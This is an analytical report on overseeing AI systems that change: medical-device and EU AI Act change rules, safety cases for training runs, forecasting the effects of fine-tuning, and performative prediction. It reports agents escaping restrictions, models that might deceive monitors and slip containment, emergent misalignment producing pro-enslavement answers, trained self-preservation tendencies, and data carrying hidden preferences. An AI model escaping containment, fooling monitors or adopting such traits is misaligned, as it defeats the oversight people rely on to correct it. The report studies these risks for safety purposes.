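A program that looks for skin cancer in photographs might find 92 per cent of melanomas. Its plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on new photographs from the same types of camera. Each new version would have to find at least 91 per cent of the melanomas in a test set from hospitals that supplied no training data. Only a version that passes could go into use without a new application, and the plan would not cover a version for pictures that patients take with their phones. The manufacturer doesn't know what parameters the next round of training will produce, but the FDA has already approved any that come from the listed method and pass the listed test.

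The limit on total loss depends on what each new version is compared with. If each version had only to be within one percentage point of the version before it, ten updates could take the program from 92 per cent to 82. A fixed minimum of 91 limits the total loss to one point. US law has a related safeguard. Manufacturers can often market a new device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, they must compare the new device with the version that the FDA authorised, not a version later changed under the plan.

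The plans are optional, as the FDA notes in its slides on the guidance, and a manufacturer may still have to apply again. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) report in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change requires a new application.

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. In the text adopted in 2024, Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. When a system continues to learn after release, Article 43(4) does not count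 changes to the system and its performance as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation.

Suppose a credit-scoring company documents that its system will retrain every month on new repayment records and that its error rate will stay below 5 per cent. Retraining within those limits needs no new assessment. An update that raises the error rate to 9 per cent falls outside the plan and may well affect compliance with the Act's accuracy requirement. If the company starts offering the scores to employers for use in hiring, the system's purpose has changed. For systems that continue to learn, Article 15 also requires providers to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs.

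The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before authorising the device, but under the EU Act, providers of many high-risk systems, including credit scoring, carry out the conformity assessment themselves. A company can therefore set generous limits without prior outside approval. Once these duties apply, authorities will depend on the records, monitoring and incident reports that the Act also requires. Kolt and colleagues welcome these sources of information but warn that it will still be difficult to decide what they mean and whether to act.

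Both instruments address the intrinsic condition of closure by allowing the system to change only within a known range. Neither holds the surroundings constant, so a new kind of patient or a recession can make the original tests misleading even if every update complies. Both instruments also work best when a system has one task and an agreed measure of success. A general-purpose agent that writes its own tools has neither, and its developer would struggle to list its changes in advance.

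### Safety cases for training runs

Developers of the most capable models often cannot predict what the next round of training will produce, but they can be required to argue beforehand that the training itself will be safe. Such an argument is called a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to decisions about developing a system, including training it.

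OpenAI addressed this on 29 September 2026, after its agents had repeatedly escaped their restrictions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes its proposed guidelines for the reinforcement-learning stage of training. Under these guidelines, a safety case would claim that a particular training run will not cause serious harm, and would support that claim in three ways. The training would avoid rewarding cheating. OpenAI would use versions of its own models to search isolated computing environments for gaps, then contain the model in those environments. A monitoring system would detect misbehaviour and automatically pause the run.

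Like a change control plan, such a case would cover a limited step. It would apply to one run with stated safeguards, and a larger run would need a new case. OpenAI had already worked this way in August, when it held back its largest planned run while testing its safeguards on smaller ones.

The strength of a safety case depends heavily on whether its safeguards fail independently. Suppose a model's attempts to escape get past containment one time in ten, and the monitor misses one attempt in ten. If the two failures are independent, one attempt in 100 succeeds unnoticed. But a model skilled enough to get past containment may also be good at deceiving the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the attempts that get through, one attempt in 20 succeeds unnoticed. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal this correlation.

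OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines also don't cover the use of models after training. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi wrote that the plan would be a great advance if OpenAI fully carried it out, but doubted it would be enough.

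OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on its frontier models on 1 October, as Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Three weeks later the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system. Revision is supposed to work by finding and fixing flaws, but a safety case should be open to criticism before the training run begins, and these flaws were announced afterwards. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI reports that it has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to release. The reviewers it names are its own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board.

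OpenAI's leaders have since proposed industry-wide standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The standards would set adjustable limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and each company would have to show that it has adequate safeguards before its models cross a limit. The limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques grows, which is the kind of adaptive rule that Kolt and colleagues recommend. OpenAI favours perplexity as the main measure of ability, which reflects how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, so a regulator who relied on them would lack the independent measurements that a control loop needs.

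## Can the effects of further training be forecast?

A developer could make a much stronger safety case for a training run if it could forecast how the training would change the model. Levy and colleagues forecast the answers of a frozen model, so whatever their forecaster learned about the model stayed true. Further training changes the model's parameters, so forecasting its effects is the most direct test of whether prediction extends to systems that learn.

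A developer may want to know how much further training will improve a model's loss or test score, which other behaviours it will change, and by how much. Researchers can now forecast scores well enough to save money on runs that would have disappointed. Their forecasts of other behaviour are better than guesswork, but can be very wrong about the size of a change and sometimes about its direction.

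### Loss and test scores

The best-known forecasts concern the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. Let N be the number of parameters and D the amount of training text. In the form that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, a *scaling law* for the loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. Developers estimate the five constants from small runs and calculate the loss of a large run before paying for it. If α is 0.3, for example, making the model ten times as large halves the second term, because 10^0.3 is about 2. The formula includes the amount of text but not its content, so scaling laws offer little insight into a specific dataset, as *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) points out.

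Luo and colleagues forecast whether fine-tuning on a particular dataset will help a particular model. They describe each planned run with 24 numbers. Fourteen come from the data, such as its size and its share of near-duplicates, and ten come from a trial of 100 training steps, such as how fast the loss falls. A statistical model trained on past runs then forecasts the fine-tuned model's score on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Luo and colleagues carried out more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. On 370 runs they had held back, the typical (root-mean-square) error was 1.47 percentage points, and 95.1 per cent of the forecasts were within 3 points of the true score.

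Whether 1.47 points is a small error depends on how much the final scores vary. If their standard deviation were 1.5 points, always guessing the average would do about as well, but if it were 10 points, the forecasts would be excellent. TuneAhead consistently beat simpler methods, including one that extrapolated the loss curve from the trial steps, so its other measurements seem to add information.

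Chance also limits any forecast of this kind. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty due to the match between data and model from uncertainty due to randomness in training. Studying the data more closely can reduce only the first kind. Luo and colleagues usually averaged each true score over three runs with different random choices, which reduces the standard deviation of the chance variation by about 42 per cent. A developer who trains the model only once should expect somewhat larger errors.

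### Whether language models can forecast training runs

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested whether language models can forecast a run that has already begun. They collected 682 real training runs. The forecaster saw the first fifth of each run's curve, along with its settings, a description and some of the code, and predicted eight later points. For a single run, the skill score is

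S = 1 − (error of the forecast) / (error of repeating the last observed value)

If repeating the last value is off by 0.3 on average and the forecast is off by 0.1, S is 0.67. A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than repeating the last value scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

On loss curves, GPT-5.6 Sol had a skill of 0.66, but a curve-fitting program given no information about the experiments scored 0.62. Language models had a larger advantage on the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, where Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 and the best curve fitter 0.13. On runs that members of the public had uploaded, often with sparse records, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.31 and no method without a language model exceeded 0.07. Skill on one kind of curve did not guarantee skill on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.65 on fine-tuning runs but −0.15 on reinforcement learning, which is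 worse than repeating the last value.

More context sometimes made the forecasts worse. Adding the description and code lowered Claude Opus 5's skill on fine-tuning runs by 0.19, although it raised the model's skill on reward curves from 0.33 to 0.43. Zhao and colleagues also tested forecasts of how AI research agents would progress on a task. The full context increased GPT-5.6 Sol's error on these forecasts by 27 per cent, and settings from a different task worked as well as the right ones. The descriptions of the training runs rarely contained anything specific to the run, so they may have given the forecaster little useful information and some irrelevant details that misled it.

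Specific information helped much more. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that froze part of the network after the observed part of the loss curve. When GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of the change, each correctly chose the run with the lower final loss in all 36 pairs. Choosing the run with the lower loss at the end of the observed part would have been right in 46 per cent of pairs. Anyone might expect freezing part of a network to hinder its learning, but GPT-5.6 Sol also came close on the size of the effect, forecasting that the change would add 0.098 to the loss when the actual increase was 0.116.

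Forecasters did worst on runs that were going to break down. Zhao and colleagues allowed each monitor to raise false alarms on 20 per cent of healthy runs. The best monitor caught 41 per cent of the failing runs, compared with the 20 per cent that random alarms at the same rate would have caught. This comparison leaves out a monitor that used the same measure the researchers had used to label many of the failures.

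Mistakes of this kind are usually tolerable. The developer either wastes computing time by continuing a bad run or misses an improvement by cancelling a good one. An unexpected change in the model's behaviour can do much more harm, and developers cannot predict it from a forecast of the loss.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI described a change of this kind, which they named emergent misalignment. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts how they fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for computer code, each followed by an answer with an undisclosed security flaw. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected. But when the researchers asked harmless questions about other subjects, some answers praised the Nazis or said that AI should enslave humans. On a selection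 of questions, 20 per cent of the answers were clearly misaligned, and on a larger set 5.9 per cent were. Without the training on insecure code, GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

The evidence suggests that experts did not foresee this. Betley called it "a totally accidental finding". Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, according to the team's account, quoted in Boing Boing (2025). The survey measured surprise, not how likely anyone would have thought the results beforehand, but the answers are hard to reconcile with specialists having expected those results.

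Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment can be predicted from the model before fine-tuning. They recorded the original model's activations on each test prompt and measured their distance from the average activations on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. It was −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning, so the pattern came from the training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations from before narrow fine-tuning could predict detailed alignment scores after it.

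The figure of −0.73 probably overstates how well one can forecast the answer to a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged harmfulness scores over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which removes much of the scatter, and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. More fundamentally, distance can be used to predict where harm will appear only if the training causes any. Some prompts would also lie close to the average of a harmless dataset, such as a collection of recipes. Li and colleagues used datasets that earlier researchers had found to cause misalignment, so someone with a new dataset would still have to find out whether it does.

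Reading the training data may not reveal what effects it will have. Qureshi, introducing an interview with Owain Evans, the founder of Truthful AI, describes an experiment with 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a person's favourite soup and composer. A model trained on them began to identify itself as Adolf Hitler, whom the facts described. She notes that the data would have passed even a thorough safety audit. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports a similar problem with data about odd but harmless tastes. It found that 5.88 per cent of coherent answers were misaligned after training on unusual aesthetic preferences, and 4.52 per cent after training on scatological ones. Other researchers had found a rate of 4.01 per cent after training on deliberately bad code. The format of the data also matters. When Li and colleagues kept the content but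 changed the format, for example by turning bad medical advice into computer code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5 per cent on average.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) scores fine-tuned models separately on eight behaviours, using 3,202 test items. It finds that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment can differ substantially in which behaviours have changed. Even a correct forecast of the overall rate would therefore not show which behaviours will change, and a hospital and a bank would worry about different ones.

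### Estimating unintended changes from the data

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to forecast which behaviours training will change, and by how much, without doing the training. They run the original model on the training examples and record its activations at the end of each one. They then average these activations, scale the average, and add the result to the model's activations while it answers test questions. If this makes the model name pandas as its favourite animal more often, for example, the forecast is that training on the data will do the same. The method takes about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning.

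Wang and colleagues ran most of their tests on data that carried a hidden preference, from which people and language models had removed anything visibly related to it. Keyword searches of these data found nothing, and neither did GPT-4o when asked to judge them, but the new method detected something. It forecast that 23.2 per cent of answers from a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 would name pandas after training, while the true figure was 63.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues show that model's starting rate only in a chart, but they give all the numbers for another model, Qwen3-14B.

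| Preference hidden in the data | Rate before training | Forecast | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were good. For Reagan, the method predicted a rise of 12.6 points, but the rate rose by 89 points. For New York, it predicted a rise, but training on data meant to favour the city almost eliminated the model's preference for it. Fine-tuning on ordinary data had much the same effect, so the fall probably came from fine-tuning itself rather than from anything hidden in the data.

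These results also depend on the choice of α. Wang and colleagues tried a range of values and used the best result as the forecast, but a developer who hasn't yet trained the model can't know which value will give the best forecast. In one test on the Reagan data, an α of 2 gave a forecast of 21.4 per cent, while an α of 3 gave 3.2 per cent, below the starting rate of 9.4 per cent.

The method looks weaker still on a test of safety. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.75 per cent of a set of hostile prompts. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on four datasets, two of ordinary instructions and two of computer code, and the rate rose each time, by 1.1 to 7.1 points. The method correctly forecast a rise in all four cases, but its forecasts were off by 4.0 points on average, compared with 4.2 for a forecast of no change. It also rated both instruction datasets as riskier than both code datasets,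 when the opposite was true, so a developer who used it to choose the safest dataset would have chosen wrongly.

### How trained traits spread to others

*From Data to Behavior* covers only a few preferences and one measure of safety. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) studied 24 traits, including cooperation, risk-taking and willingness to help with harmful requests. They used Qwen3.5-9B, its base version from before assistant training, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They fine-tuned a model on 50 answers that displayed one trait, measured how much the other 23 changed, and repeated this for each trait. These side effects, which they call *spillover*, were typically about a quarter as large as the intended change.

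Hunter and colleagues compared several ways of forecasting the spillover. In one, Claude Opus 5.5 read the test questions and scoring rules, but not the results, and made forecasts based on one of eight theories. One theory is that fine-tuning teaches only a surface style, such as warmth or hedging, and other traits change wherever that style affects their scores. Another is that fine-tuning moves the model towards a type of character it learned from its original training text. A third is that traits spread as they correlate in people, so a model trained to be narcissistic will also seek power. Claude's forecasts correlated with the actual spillover at between 0.21 and 0.35, and no theory did clearly better than letting Claude choose its own method.

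The table compares these forecasts with the alternatives. The last column converts each correlation into the chance of correctly picking the larger of two randomly chosen changes, assuming forecasts and results jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution.

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with actual spillover | Larger of two changes correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0 | 50% |
| The model's predictions about itself | 0.24 | 58% |
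| Claude Opus 5.5, best result | 0.35 | 62% |
| Average effect of the model's other fine-tuning runs | 0.58 | 70% |
| Instructing the model to show the trait, without training | 0.58 | 70% |
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 | 76% |

In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, other models' behaviour was a better guide to a model than its description of itself. A developer could therefore try a planned update on cheaper models first and measure what changes. This uses training to forecast training, but it may cost far less than a mistake in the largest model.

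Hunter and colleagues also checked how often the forecasts got the direction of change right. The models were right about themselves 60 per cent of the time, and Claude was right 64 per cent. These figures are hard to interpret because the study doesn't report how often guessing would be right. The models could answer that a trait would rise, fall or stay the same. If all three outcomes were equally common, guessing would be right a third of the time. If almost every trait moved, and rose as often as it fell, guessing between the two directions would be right about half the time. If one outcome were much more common, always predicting it might do as well as Claude. The positive correlations show that the forecasts contained some information, but the percentages alone don't show how much.

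The average effect of other fine-tuning runs is a good predictor of a new run's effect because models tend to change in the same way whatever trait the training targets. Hunter and colleagues call this shared change drift. In Qwen3.5-9B, the drift had a correlation of 0.88 across the traits with the difference between that model and its base version. Fine-tuning on almost anything seems to have undone part of the earlier training that made the model a helpful assistant. The lost preference for New York in Wang and colleagues' experiment may also have been drift.

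Training the models to be cooperative made them more willing to help with harmful requests, by 0.84 standard deviations on a log-odds scale, and more punitive. Forecasts from human psychology were wrong about the direction of both changes. Part of the first change may be drift, since fine-tuning raised Qwen3.5-9B's willingness to help with such requests by an average of 0.56 across runs, whatever their target. Training models to claim that they are sentient increased their tendency towards self-preservation by 1.10.

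The study's limits probably make forecasting look easier than it is. Hunter and colleagues excluded 24 of 240 runs in which the intended trait had hardly changed, but a forecaster could not have known beforehand which runs to exclude. They also carried out each run only once, so they can't separate the effects of the training data from chance.

### What this accuracy permits

Suppose a developer is considering 100 updates, of which 10 would make the model more willing to help with harmful requests. A forecaster that correctly classifies 64 per cent of the harmful updates and 64 per cent of the harmless ones would flag about 6 harmful updates and 32 harmless ones. If the developer tests only the flagged updates, it will find about 6 harmful ones, rather than the 4 or so it would find by testing the same number at random. So even a weak forecast is useful when tests are expensive. But if the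 developer approves the other 61 updates without testing them, 5.9 per cent of those will be harmful, compared with 10 per cent if it had no forecast.

Forecasts of this quality are therefore good enough to help a developer decide what to examine. The developer can set aside a suspicious dataset, since a false alarm usually loses only some useful data. It can also write more test questions close to the subject and format of the training data, where Li and colleagues found the most harm, and concentrate on traits that changed when it tried the update on other models. Some tests should still cover behaviours chosen at random, because a forecast like the one for New York directs attention away from the real change.

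These forecasts do not justify releasing an updated model without testing it. To apply old test results to a new version, a developer needs an upper limit on how much the outputs have changed, and none of these methods provides one. In the Reagan case, the actual rise was seven times the forecast. Hunter and colleagues likewise conclude that developers should repeat safety evaluations after any fine-tuning, even when the training data look harmless.

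A trial of forecasts could change this judgement. Before each update, the forecasters would publish an upper limit on the rate of each harmful behaviour, low enough to be useful. Other people would choose the updates, and the models would include the largest in use. If the true rates stayed within the limits for 300 independent updates, we could be 95 per cent confident that similar updates would exceed them less than about 1 per cent of the time. A developer might then reasonably skip the full tests for routine updates, though not for a new kind of training. The case for forecasting would weaken if the correlation of 0.71 between models fell close to zero for larger ones, because trying an update on a small model would then no longer help even with choosing what to test.

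## Does a prediction hold once people or systems react to it?

If forecasters publish an upper limit on how often an updated model will fail, people will act on it. A bank that reads "at most 2 per cent" may give the model harder work, and the model may then fail more often than that. In that case, the prediction itself causes the extrinsic condition for a closed system to fail. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people's reactions to a public forecast can make it false.

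### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast can also bring about what it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two kinds of hospital model. One estimates a patient's risk of dying. Doctors who see a high risk may replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, and the patient then dies. The other estimates a patient's risk of returning to hospital soon after discharge. A high risk prompts staff to follow up, and the patient stays well at home. Judging both models by comparing forecasts with outcomes would lead people to trust the first too much, because some of its mistakes come true, and the second too little, because the readmissions it helps prevent look like false alarms.

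Self-defeating forecasts are not hopeless, however. Suppose a regulator publishes a forecast p of the share of an assistant's answers that will reach customers with an error in them. The assistant makes errors in 6 per cent of its answers. Operators react by checking a share 10p of the answers, and they correct every error they find. The share of answers that reach customers with an error is then

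R(p) = 0.06 × (1 − 10p)

If the regulator publishes 6 per cent, operators check 60 per cent of the answers, and 2.4 per cent reach customers with an error. But if it publishes 3.75 per cent, operators check 37.5 per cent, and 3.75 per cent reach customers with an error, matching the published figure.

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that a correct public forecast exists whenever the reaction to it is continuous. If the forecast is a single share p between 0 and 1, and R(p) is the share that results from announcing it, then R(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1. Because R(p) − p changes without jumps, it must equal 0 for some p from 0 to 1, and at that p the outcome equals the forecast.

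If operators' reactions are not continuous, a correct forecast may not exist. Suppose operators ignore any forecast up to 4 per cent and check 60 per cent of answers after a higher one. Then 6 per cent of answers will contain an error after a forecast of 4 per cent or less, and 2.4 per cent after a higher one, so no forecast the regulator could publish would come true. Even when reactions are continuous, the proofs of 1954 show that a correct forecast exists but, as Perdomo points out, not how to find it efficiently. To calculate the forecast of 3.75 per cent, the regulator has to know how operators will react.

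It also has to decide whether to issue the correct forecast, because the false forecast of 6 per cent leaves customers with fewer errors.

### The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law

A regulator who published 6 per cent every month would soon lose this advantage. Operators would notice that the error rate never reached 6 per cent and would start checking fewer answers when they saw that figure. The reaction R that the regulator had measured would no longer apply.

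Robert Lucas raised this problem for economic policy in 1976. Economists were estimating equations from past data and using them to compare untried policies. Lucas objected that such equations describe how people behaved under the old policy, and that people may behave differently once they expect a new one.

Inflation and unemployment are the standard example. Suppose that

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

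with everything in per cent. While people expect inflation of 2 per cent, the data will show that unemployment is 5 per cent when inflation is 2, and 4 per cent when inflation is 4. A government that sees only these data may adopt 4 per cent inflation as its policy in order to keep unemployment at 4. Once people expect 4 per cent, unemployment goes back to 5, and the government is left with the higher inflation. The full equation was true throughout. The fitted relation between inflation and unemployment left out expectations, so it held only under the old policy.

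The same objection applies to McCann's replay of old refund requests under a new limit, because the agent may make different requests once the limit changes.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) quotes Goodhart's law, a related warning: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The paper gives the example of a hypothetical model that predicts students' success partly from the number of books at home. Once families know this, they can buy books, which raises the student's predicted success without improving the student. Predictions can also fail without manipulation. When a navigation app recommends the fastest road to everyone leaving a concert, the road fills up and may no longer be the fastest.

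### Retraining on data that the model has shaped

Developers usually respond to changed data by retraining. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) mainly examines whether this works when the model itself has caused the change. In one example, a bank charges higher interest to applicants with a high predicted risk of default. The higher interest makes default more likely, so the next set of data differs from the data the bank used to train its model.

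Let θ stand for the parameters of the model in use and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using it. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model predicts a case z. Perdomo and colleagues define the *performative risk* of a model as its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ)

The parameters appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the data. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk of any model. It is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data that its own use produces. Retraining a stable model on those data gives the same model back.

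Suppose a website forecasts the price of a concert ticket, and people's reactions make the average price 10 + εθ pounds, where θ is the forecast. ε is positive if sellers partly copy the forecast, and negative if a high forecast puts buyers off and so lowers the price. The website first forecasts 0, then at each retraining sets θ to the last average price it observed.

| Forecast | ε = 0.5 | ε = −0.5 | ε = 1.2 |
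|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After 1 retraining | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After 2 | 15 | 5 | 22 |
| After 3 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 36.4 |
| After 4 | 18.75 | 6.25 | 53.7 |
| In the long run | 20 | 6.67 | Grows without limit |

With ε = 0.5, each retraining halves the forecast's distance from 20, bringing it within a penny after 11 retrainings. With ε = 0.95, the forecast still settles, at 200, but takes 194 retrainings to get within a penny. With ε = 1.2, sellers raise prices by more than the forecast rises, so each retraining makes the next error larger.

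### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The three constants describe how the data react and what shape the loss has. (The letters have new meanings once more.)

The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the distribution of the data can move in response to a one-unit change in the parameters. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must be shifted to turn one into the other.

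The *smoothness* β is an upper limit on how much the slope of the loss changes when either the parameters or a case z changes by one unit.

If the loss has *strong convexity* γ, its slope rises by at least γ when the parameters move by one unit, so the loss has a single lowest point and is not too flat around it.

The proof combines these limits. Changing the model in use by one unit moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most εβ. Because the slope rises by at least γ for each unit of θ, the lowest point moves by at most εβ/γ. If that number is below 1, each retraining brings any two starting models closer together, and repeated retraining leads them to the same model. In the ticket example the loss is (z − θ)², whose slope is 2(θ − z), so β and γ are both 2 and ε must be below 1 in size, as the table suggests. No choice of loss can raise this limit,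 since γ is never larger than β.

Retraining can fail if any of the conditions is missing. Suppose the navigation app gives the probability θ that a certain road will be jammed. If θ is at most a half, all the drivers take the road and it jams. If θ is higher, they all avoid it and it stays clear. An app that starts at 0 and retrains on only the latest day will alternate between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever, and be wrong every day. No finite ε describes these drivers, because a tiny change in θ around one half reverses their choice.

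Such thresholds are common. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites public schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In data from Wisconsin, the chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff.

The theorem therefore applies to few of the systems this report concerns. A language model's loss is not strongly convex in its parameters, and even an ordinary linear model's squared error is not strongly convex on a single example. Perdomo and colleagues simulated retraining with real credit records, but they had to invent the borrowers' reactions, so the simulation can't show how large ε is for real borrowers. The theorem is more useful for diagnosis. If each retraining changes the model less than the one before, the model's effect on the data is probably weak enough for retraining to converge.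 If the changes grow, retraining more often will only make the model diverge sooner.

### Accurate forecasts of a worse world

A stable model isn't necessarily the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same mathematics applies to borrowers. Suppose a model predicts default rates of ½ + θ and ½ − θ for two equally large groups. The predictions affect the interest that people pay, so the true default rates are ½ + 0.2 + 0.2θ and ½ − 0.2 − 0.2θ.

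The stable model has θ = 0.25. It predicts default rates of 75 and 25 per cent, which match the actual rates. But its average squared error is 0.1875, while a model with θ = 1/3 has an error of 0.1833, the lowest possible. That model predicts 83 and 17 per cent when the true rates are about 77 and 23. Its exaggerated predictions push the true rates further from 50 per cent, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. A bank that looked only at average squared error would prefer this model, although it causes more people in the first group to default.

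When reactions are weak, stable and optimal models are close together. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the most that the loss can change when a case changes by one unit. Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that certifying that a model is stable requires only the data that the model has produced, while certifying that it is optimal also requires knowing what data every other model would have produced.

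Perdomo shows that forecasters can achieve something like stability however people react. A forecast is *calibrated* if, for example, events given a 30 per cent probability happen 30 per cent of the time. His method learns from observed reactions and produces forecasts that are calibrated to within a chosen margin, even if a small change in the forecast can change the reaction abruptly. With n observations, the margin shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The method can also calibrate forecasts within many subgroups at once, such as borrowers of different ages.

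The forecaster may have to choose its forecasts partly at random. If the operators check 60 per cent of answers only when the forecast is above 4 per cent, the regulator can publish exactly 4 per cent on a random 44 per cent of days and a number very slightly above 4 on the rest. Customers then see errors in 6 per cent of answers on the days with the lower forecast and in 2.4 per cent on the other days. The average is 4 per cent, so the forecast is right on average even though it is wrong every day.

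Calibrated forecasts can also be uninformative. Perdomo constructs a case in which an event's true probability is p + 0.01 if the published forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. The event might be the failure of a bank whose depositors withdraw their money when they expect it to fail. A forecaster who chooses at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is calibrated on average, to as fine a margin as one likes. But the bank then fails about half the time, and the forecasts explain none of the variation in whether it does. Their average squared error is 0.25, about as high as a forecaster can get in this case.

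If the forecaster instead published a 0 per cent chance of failure, the bank would fail 1 per cent of the time. If it published 100 per cent, the bank would fail 99 per cent of the time. The error would be 0.01 in both cases. Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster has to steer outcomes as well as match them. That is right as far as accuracy goes, but the two forecasts are equally accurate, so someone still has to decide whether saving the bank is better than destroying it.

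### Stability from algorithms with low regret

Farina and Perdomo remove most of the conditions on retraining by changing what has to be stable. Their result depends on *regret*, which compares an algorithm's record with what a single unchanging model could have achieved on the same data. Let θ₁ to θ_T be the models that the algorithm used in T rounds, and z₁ to z_T the cases that it met. Then

regret = total of ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − lowest total of ℓ(z_t; θ) for any one fixed θ

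Regret is *sublinear* if it grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round goes to zero.

When the navigation app retrains on the latest day alone, its squared error is 1 every day. A fixed forecast of one half would have had an error of 0.25 each day, so the app's regret is 75 after 100 days and keeps growing by 0.75 a day. If the app instead sets θ to the average of all past days, its forecasts run 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2 and so on, approaching one half. Its regret is then about 2.5 after 100 days and only about 3.7 after 10,000.

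Farina and Perdomo prove that any algorithm with sublinear regret leads to stability if the developer makes each prediction with a model picked at random from the T models the algorithm has produced. On the data that results from using this random mixture, no single model would have an average loss lower than the mixture's by more than regret/T. The theorem needs no assumption about how people react, because low-regret algorithms must handle an opponent who sees the current model before choosing the data, and real people cannot harm a forecaster more than such an opponent could.

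This is a large improvement on the older theory, because finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable when the data react strongly, and sometimes no such model exists. The result also covers several firms whose models affect the same people. An earlier theorem for that case required the square root of the sum of the squares of the firms' εβ/γ ratios to be below 1. Three firms with a ratio of 0.5 each would meet this condition, at 0.87, but four would not, at exactly 1. Farina and Perdomo's result needs no joint limit on these ratios, as long as every firm's algorithm has sublinear regret.

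They also cover cases in which people react to the whole history of models, not just the current one. For instance, years of recommendations may have shaped the tastes of a music service's listeners. The guarantee is weaker here because it concerns the sequence of models the service has already used and doesn't ensure that the next model will do well.

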